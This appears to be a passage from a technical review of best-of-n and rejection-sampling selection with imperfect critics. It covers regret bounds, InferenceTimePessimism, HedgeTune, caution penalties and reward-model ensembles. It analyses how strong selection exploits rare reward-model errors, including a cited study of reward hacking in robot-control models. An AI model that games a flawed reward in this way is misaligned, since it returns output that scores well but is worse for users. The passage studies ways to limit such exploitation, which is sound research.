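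This gives a rate of growth, not a specific n, because nobody knows p for real prompts. The fits also concern the height of the peak, not the n at which it occurs, so the advice about n rests mainly on the theory. The theory assumes that gold rewards are normally distributed, but Aouad and colleagues found them skewed on four test prompts they examined. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

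The bound explains why gains stop, but not why true quality falls. The critic in the proof scores each response by its expected true reward, given all the comparisons. The selected responses' average score then equals their average true reward, so selecting for higher scores never lowers quality on average. With trained reward models, quality falls because the scores differ from the expected true reward, and these errors do the most damage among the highest-ranked responses.

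## How much critic error can selection tolerate?

Azadi and colleagues ended their 2018 paper on DRS with an open question. If a critic differs from the ideal discriminator by at most a known amount, how does the performance of rejection sampling depend on that amount? Later papers have answered similar questions for the Metropolis–Hastings rule with a discriminator and for best-of-n with a reward model. The critic error a Metropolis–Hastings chain can tolerate does not depend on how long it runs, but best-of-n tolerates less error as n grows.

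### An imperfect discriminator in a Metropolis–Hastings chain

*The Implicit Metropolis-Hastings Algorithm* (Neklyudov, Egorov and Vetrov, 2019) bounds the total variation distance between the distribution of the real data and the distribution that the chain approaches. This distance, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of outputs.

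Their argument imagines a chain that starts from real data. With exact density ratios, a step would leave the distribution unchanged. An imperfect discriminator moves it by some distance Δ. Later steps may move it further, but if the chain accepts every proposal with a probability of at least b, each move is at most 1 − b times as large as the one before. The total is therefore at most

$$\Delta\left(1 + (1-b) + (1-b)^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{\Delta}{b}$$

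In the earlier example with four outputs, the generator produces the worthless output E 1% of the time, and the critic gives E a density ratio of 4 instead of 0. Starting from the real data, one step moves 1% of the probability to E, because the generator proposes E in 1% of steps and the chain always accepts it. The lowest acceptance probability, for a move from E to A, is 0.5/4 = 0.125. The final distance from the data is therefore at most 0.01/0.125 = 0.08, and the actual distance is 0.038. If the critic gives E a ratio of 40, the limit rises to 0.8 and the actual distance to 0.286. Neither limit depends on the number of proposals.

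With real images, nobody knows the densities that determine Δ. Neklyudov and colleagues therefore replaced it with a loss that one can estimate from samples. Take a random real image and a random generated one, and let ρ be the discriminator's estimate of how many times larger the real image's density ratio is. The loss L is the average of 1/ρ − ln ρ. With L* for its lowest possible value, they proved that

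$$\text{distance}^2 \le \frac{4 + 2b}{3b^3}\,(L - L^*)$$

This answers the DRS paper's question for the Metropolis–Hastings rule. As the discriminator's loss approaches its minimum, the upper bound on the distance shrinks with the square root of the remaining gap in loss.

The constant makes the guarantee weak. It is about 725 for b = 0.125, so guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 requires an excess loss below 0.000014. In the ImageNet experiment with DRS, nearly 99% of images had an acceptance probability below 1 in 10,000 before the shift γ. If b is that small, the constant exceeds a trillion. Restricting the discriminator's output would raise b, but the discriminator could not represent the true ratios if they varied that widely.

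Most discriminators train on a different loss, cross-entropy, for which the paper derives a bound that is too loose to be useful. For a discriminator that judges one image at a time, b is at most 1/4, so the bound on the squared distance is at least 288, although no distance exceeds 1. The experiments are better evidence that cross-entropy training helps. Neklyudov and colleagues trained new discriminators for two GANs and a variational autoencoder, which normally trains without a discriminator. On CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the Inception Score and FID of the selected images improved steadily as the discriminators learned.

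### Coverage and reward error

Best-of-n has no fixed target, so Huang and colleagues measured it against a comparator, which can be any distribution of responses one would like to match. The regret is the comparator's average true reward minus that of best-of-n. Their bounds on the regret depend on the critic's accuracy and on how often the base distribution produces the comparator's responses.

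They measure the critic's accuracy by its mean squared error on responses from the base distribution p:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[(\hat r(y) - r^*(y))^2\right]$$

Here $\hat r$ is the critic's score and $r^*$ is the true reward, both between 0 and 1. An ε of 0.01 means a typical score is off by about 0.01.

For a comparator q*, they measure coverage by the average density ratio over its responses:

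$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q^*}\left[\frac{q^*(y)}{p(y)}\right]$$

If a quarter of a language model's answers are correct and the comparator returns only those, in their original proportions, then C = 4. If the comparator is the base distribution, C = 1. A large C means poor coverage, because the comparator relies on responses that the base distribution rarely produces.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality connects the two quantities. For any distribution q, with $C_q$ for its average density ratio,

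$$\mathbb{E}_{q}|\hat r - r^*| = \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\frac{q}{p}\,|\hat r - r^*|\right] \le \sqrt{C_q\,\varepsilon^2}$$

A critic with a typical error of 0.01 on the model's ordinary responses can have an average error of up to 0.02 on the selected responses when $C_q = 4$, and up to 0.1 when $C_q = 100$.

Some of this loss is unavoidable. Huang and colleagues prove that when $C \ge 16$, no method of drawing and scoring responses can guarantee a regret below $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. Their proof uses a reward model that gives every response the same score, so the scores can't show which responses are better. A true reward that varies only slightly can still be higher for the comparator's responses than for the method's.

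### How the best n depends on coverage and error

Leaving out constant factors, Huang and colleagues prove that the regret of best-of-n is at most about

$$\frac{C \ln(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

provided that n is large enough compared with C ln(1/ε).

The term with C covers the risk that none of the n draws is as good as the comparator's responses. The derivation compares best-of-n with a hypothetical rejection sampler that uses the same n draws to approximate the comparator. Best-of-n always returns the draw the critic scores highest, so its score is at least as high as the sampler's. With more draws, the sampler approximates the comparator more accurately, so the term shrinks.

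The term with √n covers exploitation. No density ratio under best-of-n exceeds n, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its average error to $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$.

With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the terms have these values:

| n | Coverage term | Exploitation term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 277 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
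| 10,000 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The terms are equal near n = 277. At n = 10,000, the bound is vacuous, because regret can't exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Because the constants are missing, these numbers show how the bound changes with n, not how much reward best-of-n would lose. If the critic's typical error is 0.1 instead of 0.01, the sum is above 1 for every n. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be conservative, because mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a critic's quality.

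In general, the terms are equal at

$$n = \left(\frac{C \ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2/3}$$

and the regret there is about $(C\varepsilon^2 \ln(1/\varepsilon))^{1/3}$. Apart from the logarithm, it falls in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the limit for the best possible method falls in proportion to ε. To reduce this bound tenfold, someone using best-of-n would need a critic about 32 times as accurate, compared with ten times for an ideal method. Choosing this n also requires knowing C and ε, which can differ from prompt to prompt. Huang and colleagues note that it may be impossible in practice to know where overoptimization begins.

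### Rare responses with large errors

A pessimistic upper bound doesn't prove that best-of-n can do so badly. Huang and colleagues therefore construct cases in which it does. One of them has only three possible responses. For n = 2,500, with C = 10 and ε = 0.01 as before, it looks like this:

| Response | Base probability | True reward | Critic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 90% | 0 | 0 |
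| Good | 10% | 1 | 0.978 |
| Overrated | 0.02% | 0.5 | 1 |

The comparator always returns the good response. The critic's large error of 0.5 on the overrated response adds only 0.0002 × 0.25 = 0.00005 to the mean squared error. The small error on the good response adds the same amount, so the total is 0.0001, or ε².

Best-of-2,500 has a 39% chance of drawing the overrated response and returns it whenever it does, so its regret is about 0.20. With the same critic, best-of-50 has a regret of about 0.01, because it seldom draws the overrated response and nearly always draws the good one.

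For other values of n, the construction gives the overrated response a probability of 1/(2n) and an error of $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$, up to a maximum of 1. At n = 10,000, a worthless response with probability 1 in 20,000 can get a perfect score without raising ε above 0.01. Best-of-10,000 returns it 39% of the time. A larger n can therefore lead selection to return rarer and more seriously overrated responses, even though the critic's average error is the same.

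In the three-response case, a smaller n solves the problem. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which a smaller n causes substantial regret. In these cases, the responses are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Response i has a base probability of $3/4^i$ and, up to some cutoff, a comparator probability of $1/2^i$, so the density ratio doubles with each response. After the cutoff, the ratio stays constant. If the cutoff is response 20, C is only about 7.7, but the largest density ratio is about a million. The comparator gets part of its reward from responses that are unlikely to appear in a small number of draws, so any method with n draws can have a regret of roughly 1/n. With many draws, best-of-n can instead have a regret of roughly $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$ from exploitation. These two losses are equal at a regret of about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, so for every n there is a case in which best-of-n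 does at least that badly, up to logarithmic factors.

### Uniform coverage

Best-of-n has a much better guarantee if the comparator's largest density ratio, $C_\infty$, is also small. Huang and colleagues call this uniform coverage. For n of at least $C_\infty$, the regret is then at most about

$$e^{-n/C_\infty} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With $C_\infty = 10$ and ε = 0.01, this bound is about 0.08 at n = 46, compared with 0.33 for the earlier bound at n = 277. It is smaller because the imaginary rejection sampler's risk of accepting nothing falls exponentially with n if no density ratio exceeds 10. If the ratio is 10 only on average, some of the comparator's responses may require far more draws.

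Uniform coverage allows a smaller n, but the exploitation term remains. The three-response case has $C_\infty = 10$, and best-of-2,500 still does badly there.

Tasks with right and wrong answers fit this condition well. If the comparator returns only correct answers in their original proportions, every correct answer has the same density ratio, so $C_\infty$ equals $C$. All the tasks in Huang and colleagues' main experiments were of this kind, and they think this is why best-of-n often did about as well as the more complicated algorithm they propose. For graded rewards, they expect $C_\infty$ to be much larger than $C$, as in their example with infinitely many responses.

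### Ranking errors and win rate

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, by Ved Sriraman and Adam Block, reaches a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n than the paper by Huang and colleagues, which Block also worked on. Sriraman and Block measure performance by win rate against the base distribution instead of average true reward, and critic error by a ranking error δ instead of squared error. δ is the probability that the critic and the true reward disagree about which of two random base responses is better. If the responses tie under only one of the two, that counts as half a disagreement.

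They also measure coverage differently. For any number M, let $E_M$ be the part of the comparator's probability that lies above M times the base probability:

$$E_M = \sum_y \max\left(0,\; q^*(y) - M\,p(y)\right)$$

If no density ratio exceeds M, $E_M$ is zero. The steps of their proof show that the regret in win rate is at most

$$(n + M)\,\delta + E_M + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-n/M}$$

for every choice of M. The term nδ measures exploitation, since best-of-n can make ranking errors at most n times as common.

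This bound has no unspecified constants, so it gives numerical limits. Suppose the comparator's largest density ratio is 10 and the critic misranks one pair in 1,000. With M = 10 and n = 69, the win rate of best-of-n is at most 8 percentage points below the comparator's. At n = 1,000, the bound exceeds 1 and is therefore vacuous. If the critic misranks one pair in ten, the bound is already vacuous at n = 10.

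Sriraman and Block also prove that no other method of drawing and scoring responses can have a much better guarantee. Their argument uses excellent responses that the critic underrates. Such responses can have a base probability of about δ without raising the ranking error above δ. The comparator makes them M times as likely, but a method that relies on the critic has no basis for preferring them. With the best choice of n, best-of-n matches this limit up to a logarithmic factor.

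The three-response case shows how best-of-n can have a low average reward but a high win rate. For n = 2,500, the overrated response is worth half as much as the good one, but it beats every ordinary response. Against a random base response, the overrated response wins 90% of the time and the good response wins 95% of the time, counting ties as half. Best-of-2,500 therefore loses about 0.20 in average reward but only about 2 percentage points in win rate.

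Raising n too far can still reduce the win rate. In the version for n = 10,000, the overrated response is worthless, so it ties with ordinary responses and has a win rate of 45%. Best-of-10,000 returns it 39% of the time, which lowers the overall win rate by about 20 points.

### Which analysis suits which use

The two papers can both be right because they assume different things:

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
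|---|---|---|
| Goal | High average true reward | High win rate |
| Critic's error | Mean squared difference between score and true reward | Share of pairs that the critic misranks |
| Coverage | Average density ratio, C | Comparator probability above M times the base, $E_M$ |
| Best-of-n with the best n | Not optimal in general, but nearly optimal under uniform coverage | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
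| Best-of-n with too large an n | Can exploit the critic | Can exploit the critic |

A critic's ranking error and squared error do not bound each other. If its scores are always half the true reward, its ranking is perfect but its squared error is not zero. Suppose instead that 10% of responses are excellent and the rest are almost equally poor. A critic with slightly noisy scores can then have a tiny squared error but misrank at least 20% of pairs. These mistakes are between poor responses of nearly equal value, so they hardly affect average reward.

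Sriraman and Block object that squared error depends on the scale of the scores, although best-of-n does not. This objection is weaker against Huang's guarantee for best-of-n than it may seem, because the bound also holds for whichever ranking-preserving rescaling gives the smallest squared error, even if nobody knows what that rescaling is.

Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that there may be no true numerical reward for the scores to match if people only ever compare responses. The Bradley–Terry formula turns comparisons into numbers, but large differences are hard to learn. Under the formula, people prefer the better response 99.3% of the time when the reward gap is 5, and 99.995% of the time when it is 10. Distinguishing the two gaps takes hundreds of comparisons or more, and the number grows exponentially with the size of the gap.

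Win rate is the more natural goal for chat responses because evaluators usually ask which of two answers people prefer. Average reward is the better goal when the size of a failure matters. A medical answer with a dangerous dose and one with a clumsy sentence may each lose one comparison, but the dangerous answer does far more harm. Sriraman and Block prove that if rewards have no upper limit, selection can lose an arbitrarily large amount of average reward even when the ranking error is tiny.

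For answers that are simply right or wrong, the choice makes no difference. If the base distribution is correct with probability p and the selected responses with probability a, the win rate is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a - p}{2}$$

so raising one raises the other. Both papers conclude that best-of-n is close to optimal in this case if n is well chosen.

Many evaluations measure the win rate against a different model, such as GPT-4, instead of the base distribution. Sriraman and Block extend their result to such opponents, but the exploitation term then grows by a factor of L, the largest density ratio between the opponent and the base distribution. A much stronger opponent may often give answers that the base model almost never produces, which would make L very large and the guarantee useless.

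### Why a low average error says little about the top scores

When n is large, best-of-n returns a response from the top 1/n of the critic's ranking about 63% of the time. These top responses contribute little to an average over all responses, so a critic whose mean squared error is ε² overall can have a mean squared error as high as nε² among them. For example, a critic with a root-mean-square error of 0.01 overall can have an error of 0.1 in the top hundredth and 1 in the top ten-thousandth.

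Ranking accuracy can be just as uninformative. In the three-response case for n = 2,500, the critic misranks only one pair in 25,000, but best-of-n still loses a fifth of the available reward.

An average also doesn't show whether the critic's scores are too high or too low. If the critic in that case had scored the rare response 0 instead of 1, the error would still be 0.5 and ε would be the same, but best-of-2,500 would almost always return the good response.

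Ordinary testing can easily miss such errors. When the overrated response has a probability of 1 in 5,000, a test of the critic on 1,000 random responses has about an 82% chance of missing it. When the probability is 1 in 20,000, the chance is about 95%.

A limit on the largest error would give a stronger guarantee. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) proves a bound on the regret of best-of-n that grows with the critic's largest error on any response. The basic reason is that if no score is off by more than 0.05, the response best-of-n returns is at most 0.10 worse than the best of the n draws, however large n is. But testing a sample of responses can't establish the largest error among all possible responses. It is more practical to have people judge the responses that best-of-n selects, though at n = 10,000 each judgment requires 10,000 draws.

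## Which selection rules limit exploitation of a reward model?

With best-of-n, drawing more samples makes the reward model's rare errors more likely to affect which response is selected. Some newer rules limit how much selection can increase the probability of any response, so extra samples only bring the output distribution closer to a fixed target distribution. Others use true rewards to choose n, lower the scores of unfamiliar responses, or combine several reward models.

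### A rejection rule with a penalized reward

Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims at the distribution q that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[\hat r(y)] - \frac{\beta}{2}\,(C_q - 1)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the critic's score and $C_q$ is the average density ratio over q's responses. The quantity $C_q - 1$ is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, so this is the RLHF objective with a different penalty in place of KL divergence. The optimal q gives each response the density ratio

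$$w(y) = \mathrm{relu}\left(\frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. In this formula λ is a cutoff, unrelated to the λ of soft best-of-n. Responses that score below the cutoff get no weight, and above it the weight rises in a straight line.

The program follows four steps:

1. It draws N responses and scores them.
2. It finds the λ at which the N weights average 1. Raising λ never raises a weight, so the program can find the right value by sorting the scores.
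3. It computes the largest weight any response could have, $M = (r_{max} - \lambda)/\beta$, where $r_{max}$ is the highest possible score.
4. It goes through the responses, accepts each with probability min(w/M, 1), and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one more draw.

Suppose five responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and β is 0.12. The cutoff is then 0.6, so the first three responses have a weight of 0. The other two have weights of 1.67 and 3.33, and M is 3.33. The program accepts the fourth response half the time and the fifth every time.

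DRS follows nearly the same steps:

| | DRS | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's output | Logit ℓ(x) | Score $\hat r(y)$ |
| Weight | $e^{\ell(x)}$, an estimated density ratio | $\mathrm{relu}((\hat r(y) - \lambda)/\beta)$, a penalized reward |
| Scale of the weights | Set by the discriminator | Set by λ, so that the weights average 1 |
| Cap on the weight | Exponential of the highest logit so far | $(r_{max} - \lambda)/\beta$ |
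| Acceptance probability | Weight divided by cap, then shifted by γ | Weight divided by cap |
| What the user chooses | γ, for a practical acceptance rate | β, for how far to trust the critic |

Rejection sampling with a GAN discriminator and InferenceTimePessimism both accept samples at random, with a probability that depends on a capped weight. The discriminator's weight estimates the ratio of an image's density under the real distribution to its density under the generator's. InferenceTimePessimism instead constructs its ratio from the reward model's score, and β determines how large that ratio can get.

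### Why the guarantee does not worsen as N grows

For a fixed β, increasing the number of draws N brings the output distribution closer to q, which doesn't depend on N. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no response is more than 1 + 1/β times as likely under q as under the base distribution.

The penalty also limits the average damage. As in the previous section, let C be the comparator's coverage and ε² the critic's mean squared error. Since q is the optimum, its penalized score is at least as high as the comparator's. Critic errors can distort this comparison by at most $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ on the comparator's responses and $\sqrt{C_q\varepsilon^2}$ on q's, so the regret of q is at most

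$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2} + \frac{\beta C}{2} + \left(\sqrt{C_q\varepsilon^2} - \frac{\beta C_q}{2}\right)$$

The bracketed term, which accounts for exploitation, never exceeds ε²/(2β), because the penalty grows in proportion to $C_q$ while the possible error grows only with its square root. With $\beta = \sqrt{\varepsilon^2/C}$, the full bound is $2\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which is within a constant factor of the best bound any method can achieve. For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, it is about 0.06, compared with 0.33 for best-of-n at its best n, though the 0.33 figure omits constants.

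In the earlier example, best-of-10,000 returned a worthless response 39% of the time. With the β above, q returns it less than 0.1% of the time.

This protection takes more draws than best-of-n. Leaving out a constant, N must be at least $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon}$, or about 3,300 in this example, whereas the best n for best-of-n was about 277. According to Huang and colleagues, true reward can still fall somewhat as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it can't fall below that level.

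They also compare their rule with rejection sampling for the KL-penalized target, the method behind RSO, and raise two objections to the KL penalty. For some problems, no β achieves the guarantee above. The density ratio can also reach $e^{1/\beta}$ for scores between 0 and 1, and rejection sampling needs a similar number of draws. At β = 0.1, that is about 22,000, compared with a cap of 11 under the χ² penalty. The same β doesn't mean the same selection pressure under both penalties, but as β shrinks, an exponential weight becomes impractical much sooner than a linear one. DRS also has an exponential weight, which helps explain why it rejected nearly every ImageNet image before Azadi and colleagues added the shift γ.

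### How it compared with best-of-n

Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm with four language models and four reward models on GSM8K, MATH, and the college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. For each question, they generated about 20,000 responses and drew repeated samples from this pool. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on GSM8K for two of the language models, relative to a response drawn without selection. Best-of-n used n = 8,192.

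| Language model and rule | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, InferenceTimePessimism | +0.9% | +5.6% | +12.0% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Mini, best-of-n | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| Mistral-7B, InferenceTimePessimism | +4.2% | +25.4% | +57.3% | +53.2% |
| Mistral-7B, best-of-n | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |

With OASST, the smallest reward model, best-of-8,192 did worse than no selection for all four language models on GSM8K, and InferenceTimePessimism avoided this. With ARMO-RM, the largest, best-of-n did better than InferenceTimePessimism for all four. Across the 44 combinations of language model, reward model and test, InferenceTimePessimism did better than best-of-n in 28 and worse in 15, but many of the differences were within the margin of error.

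This comparison favors InferenceTimePessimism because it uses the best β for each case but fixes n at 8,192. Huang and colleagues say that best-of-n with a well-chosen n performed similarly. Sriraman and Block describe tuned best-of-n as mostly better, either in accuracy or in the number of samples it needed. The advantage of InferenceTimePessimism is that a large N is safe once β is set. In the experiments, though, it fell back on best-of-n when it accepted no samples, which slightly reduced accuracy at low β.

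A penalty is unnecessary when the reward model scores a correct answer highest, as ARMO-RM did on one GSM8K problem that Huang and colleagues examined. A large n is then safe, and a rule that sometimes returns lower-scoring answers reduces accuracy without any benefit.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, repeated the comparison with up to 1,024 draws. They found that InferenceTimePessimism avoided the decline but stopped improving early. For each prompt, their method chooses a weight between the exponential weight of the KL penalty and the linear weight of the χ² penalty, moving toward the linear weight when many responses score close to the maximum. They report that this reached higher true rewards than either fixed rule. However, the method's estimate of how scores are spread near the top can be noisy with fewer than 50 draws.

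Hsu and colleagues' result may understate what InferenceTimePessimism can do, because the linear weight in their formulas has no cutoff λ. Without the cutoff, a response that scores 1 can have at most twice the weight of one that scores 0.5. With it, the lower-scoring response can have zero weight.

### A cap that uses only the ranking

Sriraman and Block fix the cap more directly. Their regularized best-of-n maximizes

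$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[\hat r(y)] - r_{max}\,E_M(q)$$

where $E_M(q)$ is the part of q's probability that lies above M times the base probability. The penalty is zero until a response becomes M times as likely as before. Beyond that point, it costs at least as much as any possible gain in score. The best strategy is therefore to raise the highest-scoring responses to exactly M times their base probability, which means sampling from the top 1/M of the critic's ranking.

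A program can approximate this by drawing N responses and returning one at random from the top N/M, rounded up. With N = 1,000 and M = 10, it picks from the top 100. If N equals M, the rule is ordinary best-of-M. For a ranking error δ, the regret in win rate is at most of the order of

$$E_M(q^*) + M\delta + \frac{1}{N}$$

where q* is the comparator. The exploitation term is Mδ instead of the nδ of best-of-n, so N can grow without increasing it. In the example with the worthless response, this rule with M = 10 would return that response in about 0.05% of cases.

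Like the hard threshold that Azadi and colleagues tried on GANs, this rule can lose variety.

Sriraman and Block also prove that the χ² penalty can do far worse than their rule when win rate is the goal, even with the best β. The reason is that it uses the sizes of the scores. Suppose the base distribution and the critic's scores are as follows:

| Response | Base probability | True rank | Critic's score |
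|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10% | Best | 0.01 |
| Ordinary | 89.9% | Middle | 0 |
| Overrated | 0.1% | Worst | 1 |

The critic misranks only one pair in 500. But when the cutoff is 0, the χ² rule gives the overrated response 100 times the weight of the good one. The overrated response is also 100 times rarer, so the rule returns each of them half the time. A lower cutoff gives weight to ordinary responses too, and a higher one favors the overrated response even more. No β gives a win rate above 50% against the base distribution, whereas choosing at random from the top tenth of responses gives 94%.

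This example is consistent with Huang and colleagues' guarantee, which assumes that the scores are close in size to the true rewards, but it shows that a good ranking alone isn't enough for their rule to work well. Replacing the scores with their quantiles would remove most of the problem here. Sriraman and Block base the case for their own rule on proofs, and they expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice unless someone needs performance that never worsens as N grows.

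### Finding the turning point with true rewards

Best-of-n can also avoid a decline if the user stops at the right n. HedgeTune, from Khalaf and colleagues, looks for that point in a set of responses that have both a critic's score and a true reward. It first converts the scores to quantiles u. With Q(u) for the average true reward at quantile u, the best n satisfies

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

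The left side is the derivative of best-of-n's average true reward with respect to n. The factor 1 + n ln u is positive above the quantile $e^{-1/n}$ and negative below it, because a larger n moves probability from the lower region to the higher one. At n = 16, this quantile is the 94th percentile. The program estimates the integral from the data and uses a standard root-finding method to solve for the n at which it equals zero. Similar conditions give the best strength for soft best-of-n and the best μ for Best-of-Poisson.

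The true rewards can come from a stronger language model acting as a judge, or from a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every response. Khalaf and colleagues describe this as a one-time calibration. But the labeled data must include enough responses near the turning point. A random sample of 1,000 responses has only about ten in the top 1%, the region that matters most when n is around 100.

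They tested HedgeTune with the artificial critic described earlier. When the critic's errors were confined to the top 5% of its ranking, soft best-of-n at the tuned strength had about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onward. In a more realistic test, they trained 44-million-parameter critics on a larger reward model's choices and applied them to 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When true reward rose and then fell as selection strengthened, HedgeTune located the peak for best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson, while soft best-of-n stayed at the peak value. When a critic was misleading at every strength, the best setting was not to select at all.

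HedgeTune assumes that the true reward has only one turning point, but it can have more, and a root could then be a low point or the lower of two peaks. Anyone with the labels could instead use the formula from Gao and colleagues to calculate the average true reward at every n, and pick the n with the highest average.

Softer selection has also had weaker results. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied soft best-of-n to models that control robots, with 75 candidates in each of 60 test cases. No single selection strength gave both the most safely completed tasks and the fewest safety violations for every type of critic error. The paper describes the benefit as modest.

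### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar responses

Yu and colleagues change the critic's score instead of the selection rule. Their method, called caution, trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations at one layer. The training data are ordinary responses from the language model, with no labels for quality. The small network's predictions should be accurate for familiar kinds of response and inaccurate for unusual ones, so a large prediction error suggests that the critic's score is unreliable. With a(y) for the squared prediction error and κ for the strength of the penalty, best-of-n then uses the score

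$$\hat r(y) - \kappa\,a(y)$$

InferenceTimePessimism weights each response by its score alone, regardless of how unusual the response is. Yu and colleagues consider it too conservative because it limits reliable high scores as much as unreliable ones.

They trained the small network only on GSM8K questions and added caution to the OASST best-of-n tests described earlier. The table shows accuracy at n = 512, with the highest accuracy at any n in parentheses.

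| Test | Reward model alone | Caution | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% (79.3%) | 81.1% (82.6%) | 80.3% (81.3%) |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% (11.5%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% (17.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline in accuracy and raised the peak. The paper describes the improvement as steady as n increases, but accuracy with caution fell by 1.5 points after its peak. The reported gain of 15.5% is relative and compares caution's peak with the reward model's result at n = 512. At n = 512 for both, the gain is 9.6 percentage points.

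The last column is surprising because the penalty alone doesn't measure quality. It selects the most typical response, and on the two harder tests this worked better than including the reward model. These results therefore reflect the weakness of OASST on these questions as much as the value of correcting it.

Part of the benefit of caution may come from formatting. In one example, the response that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format, and caution moved it to 996th place. In another, caution moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th place to first.

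Predicting the reward model's activations worked better than predicting the outputs of a randomly initialized network. When Yu and colleagues used the random network as the target, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. A more powerful predictor did slightly worse than a simple one, apparently because it could predict the activations for unusual responses too.

### Combining several critics

If critics make different errors, averaging their scores should reduce the influence of any one error. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this by pretraining five language models that differed only in their random seeds, and then turning each into several reward models. On Reddit summaries, they compared best-of-n responses with unselected ones, using a larger reward model as the judge:

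| Critic | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five from the same pretrained model | 87.3% |
| Five from different pretrained models | 90.0% |

Separate pretraining helped because two critics from different pretrained models picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time, even though the critics had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. PaLM 2, used as a judge that had not seen the preference data, also favored the combined critics over single ones.

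Combining critics stops helping when they share an error. Eisenstein and colleagues showed this with reinforcement learning, which changed the outputs more than best-of-n did. The share of assistant responses written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data, and summaries doubled in length. All the critics gave these changes higher scores, so combining the critics didn't help.

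### Costs and remaining errors

| Rule | Draws for each answer | What the user needs in advance | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferenceTimePessimism | Roughly 1/β, times a logarithm | β, which depends on coverage and the critic's average error | Overrating of common responses |
| Random choice from the top 1/M | At least M, and preferably several times M | M, which depends on coverage and ranking error | Overrating of common responses |
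| Best-of-n with HedgeTune | The n at the turning point | True rewards for a set of responses | All ranking errors, though it stops before they cause a decline |
| Caution | n, plus an extra check about as costly as scoring | Ordinary responses for training, and a penalty strength | Errors on familiar-looking responses |
| Combined critics | n, with every critic scoring each draw | Several reward models, preferably with separate pretraining | Errors that the critics share |

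A cap works against rare errors because a rare response stays fairly rare even after it becomes M times as likely, but it does little against common errors. If a tenth of all responses are padded and the critic scores them all above the rest, choosing from the top tenth returns only padded responses. Caution would probably miss this error too, because padded responses would be familiar from its training data. HedgeTune could use the true rewards to detect that selection was doing harm, but it could only correct for this by reducing selection.

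### Can a reward model be calibrated?

Calibration improved both DRS and the MH-GAN because those methods use the discriminator's probabilities directly. Turning a reward model's score into the probability that a response is correct takes an additional calibration step, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains.

One could fit a curve from score to probability using responses known to be correct or incorrect, much as Turner and colleagues fitted one for discriminators. If the curve always rises, it preserves the ranking, so best-of-n returns the same response. The curve could still help rules that use the sizes of scores, such as InferenceTimePessimism and soft best-of-n, or let a program detect when even the highest-scoring response is probably wrong.

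A curve that can fall as well as rise would be more useful. It would estimate Q(u), the average true reward at each quantile u of the score, and a program could return the draw with the highest estimate instead of the highest score. If true reward fell above the 99th percentile, for example, the program could skip those draws. If the estimates were exact, taking more draws would never lower the average true reward.

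Getting accurate labels is the main obstacle. Developers already have them for a discriminator, since they know which images are real. For a reward model, someone must judge the responses, and a random sample of responses contains few of the top-ranked ones that strong selection returns.

Preference probabilities are easier to check, because if a reward model gives one response a 73% chance of beating another, people should prefer it in about 73% of such cases. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measures the calibration of Bradley–Terry reward models on RewardBench 2, where each question comes with several candidate responses and a known correct one.

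A reward model that is well calibrated on ordinary comparisons may be poorly calibrated on selected responses. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if no set of scores fits people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses people compared. For example, if people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no scores can reproduce all three preferences, and the best-fitting scores change with how often each pair is compared. Selection changes which responses appear, so the scores that best fit the base distribution may fit the selected responses poorly.
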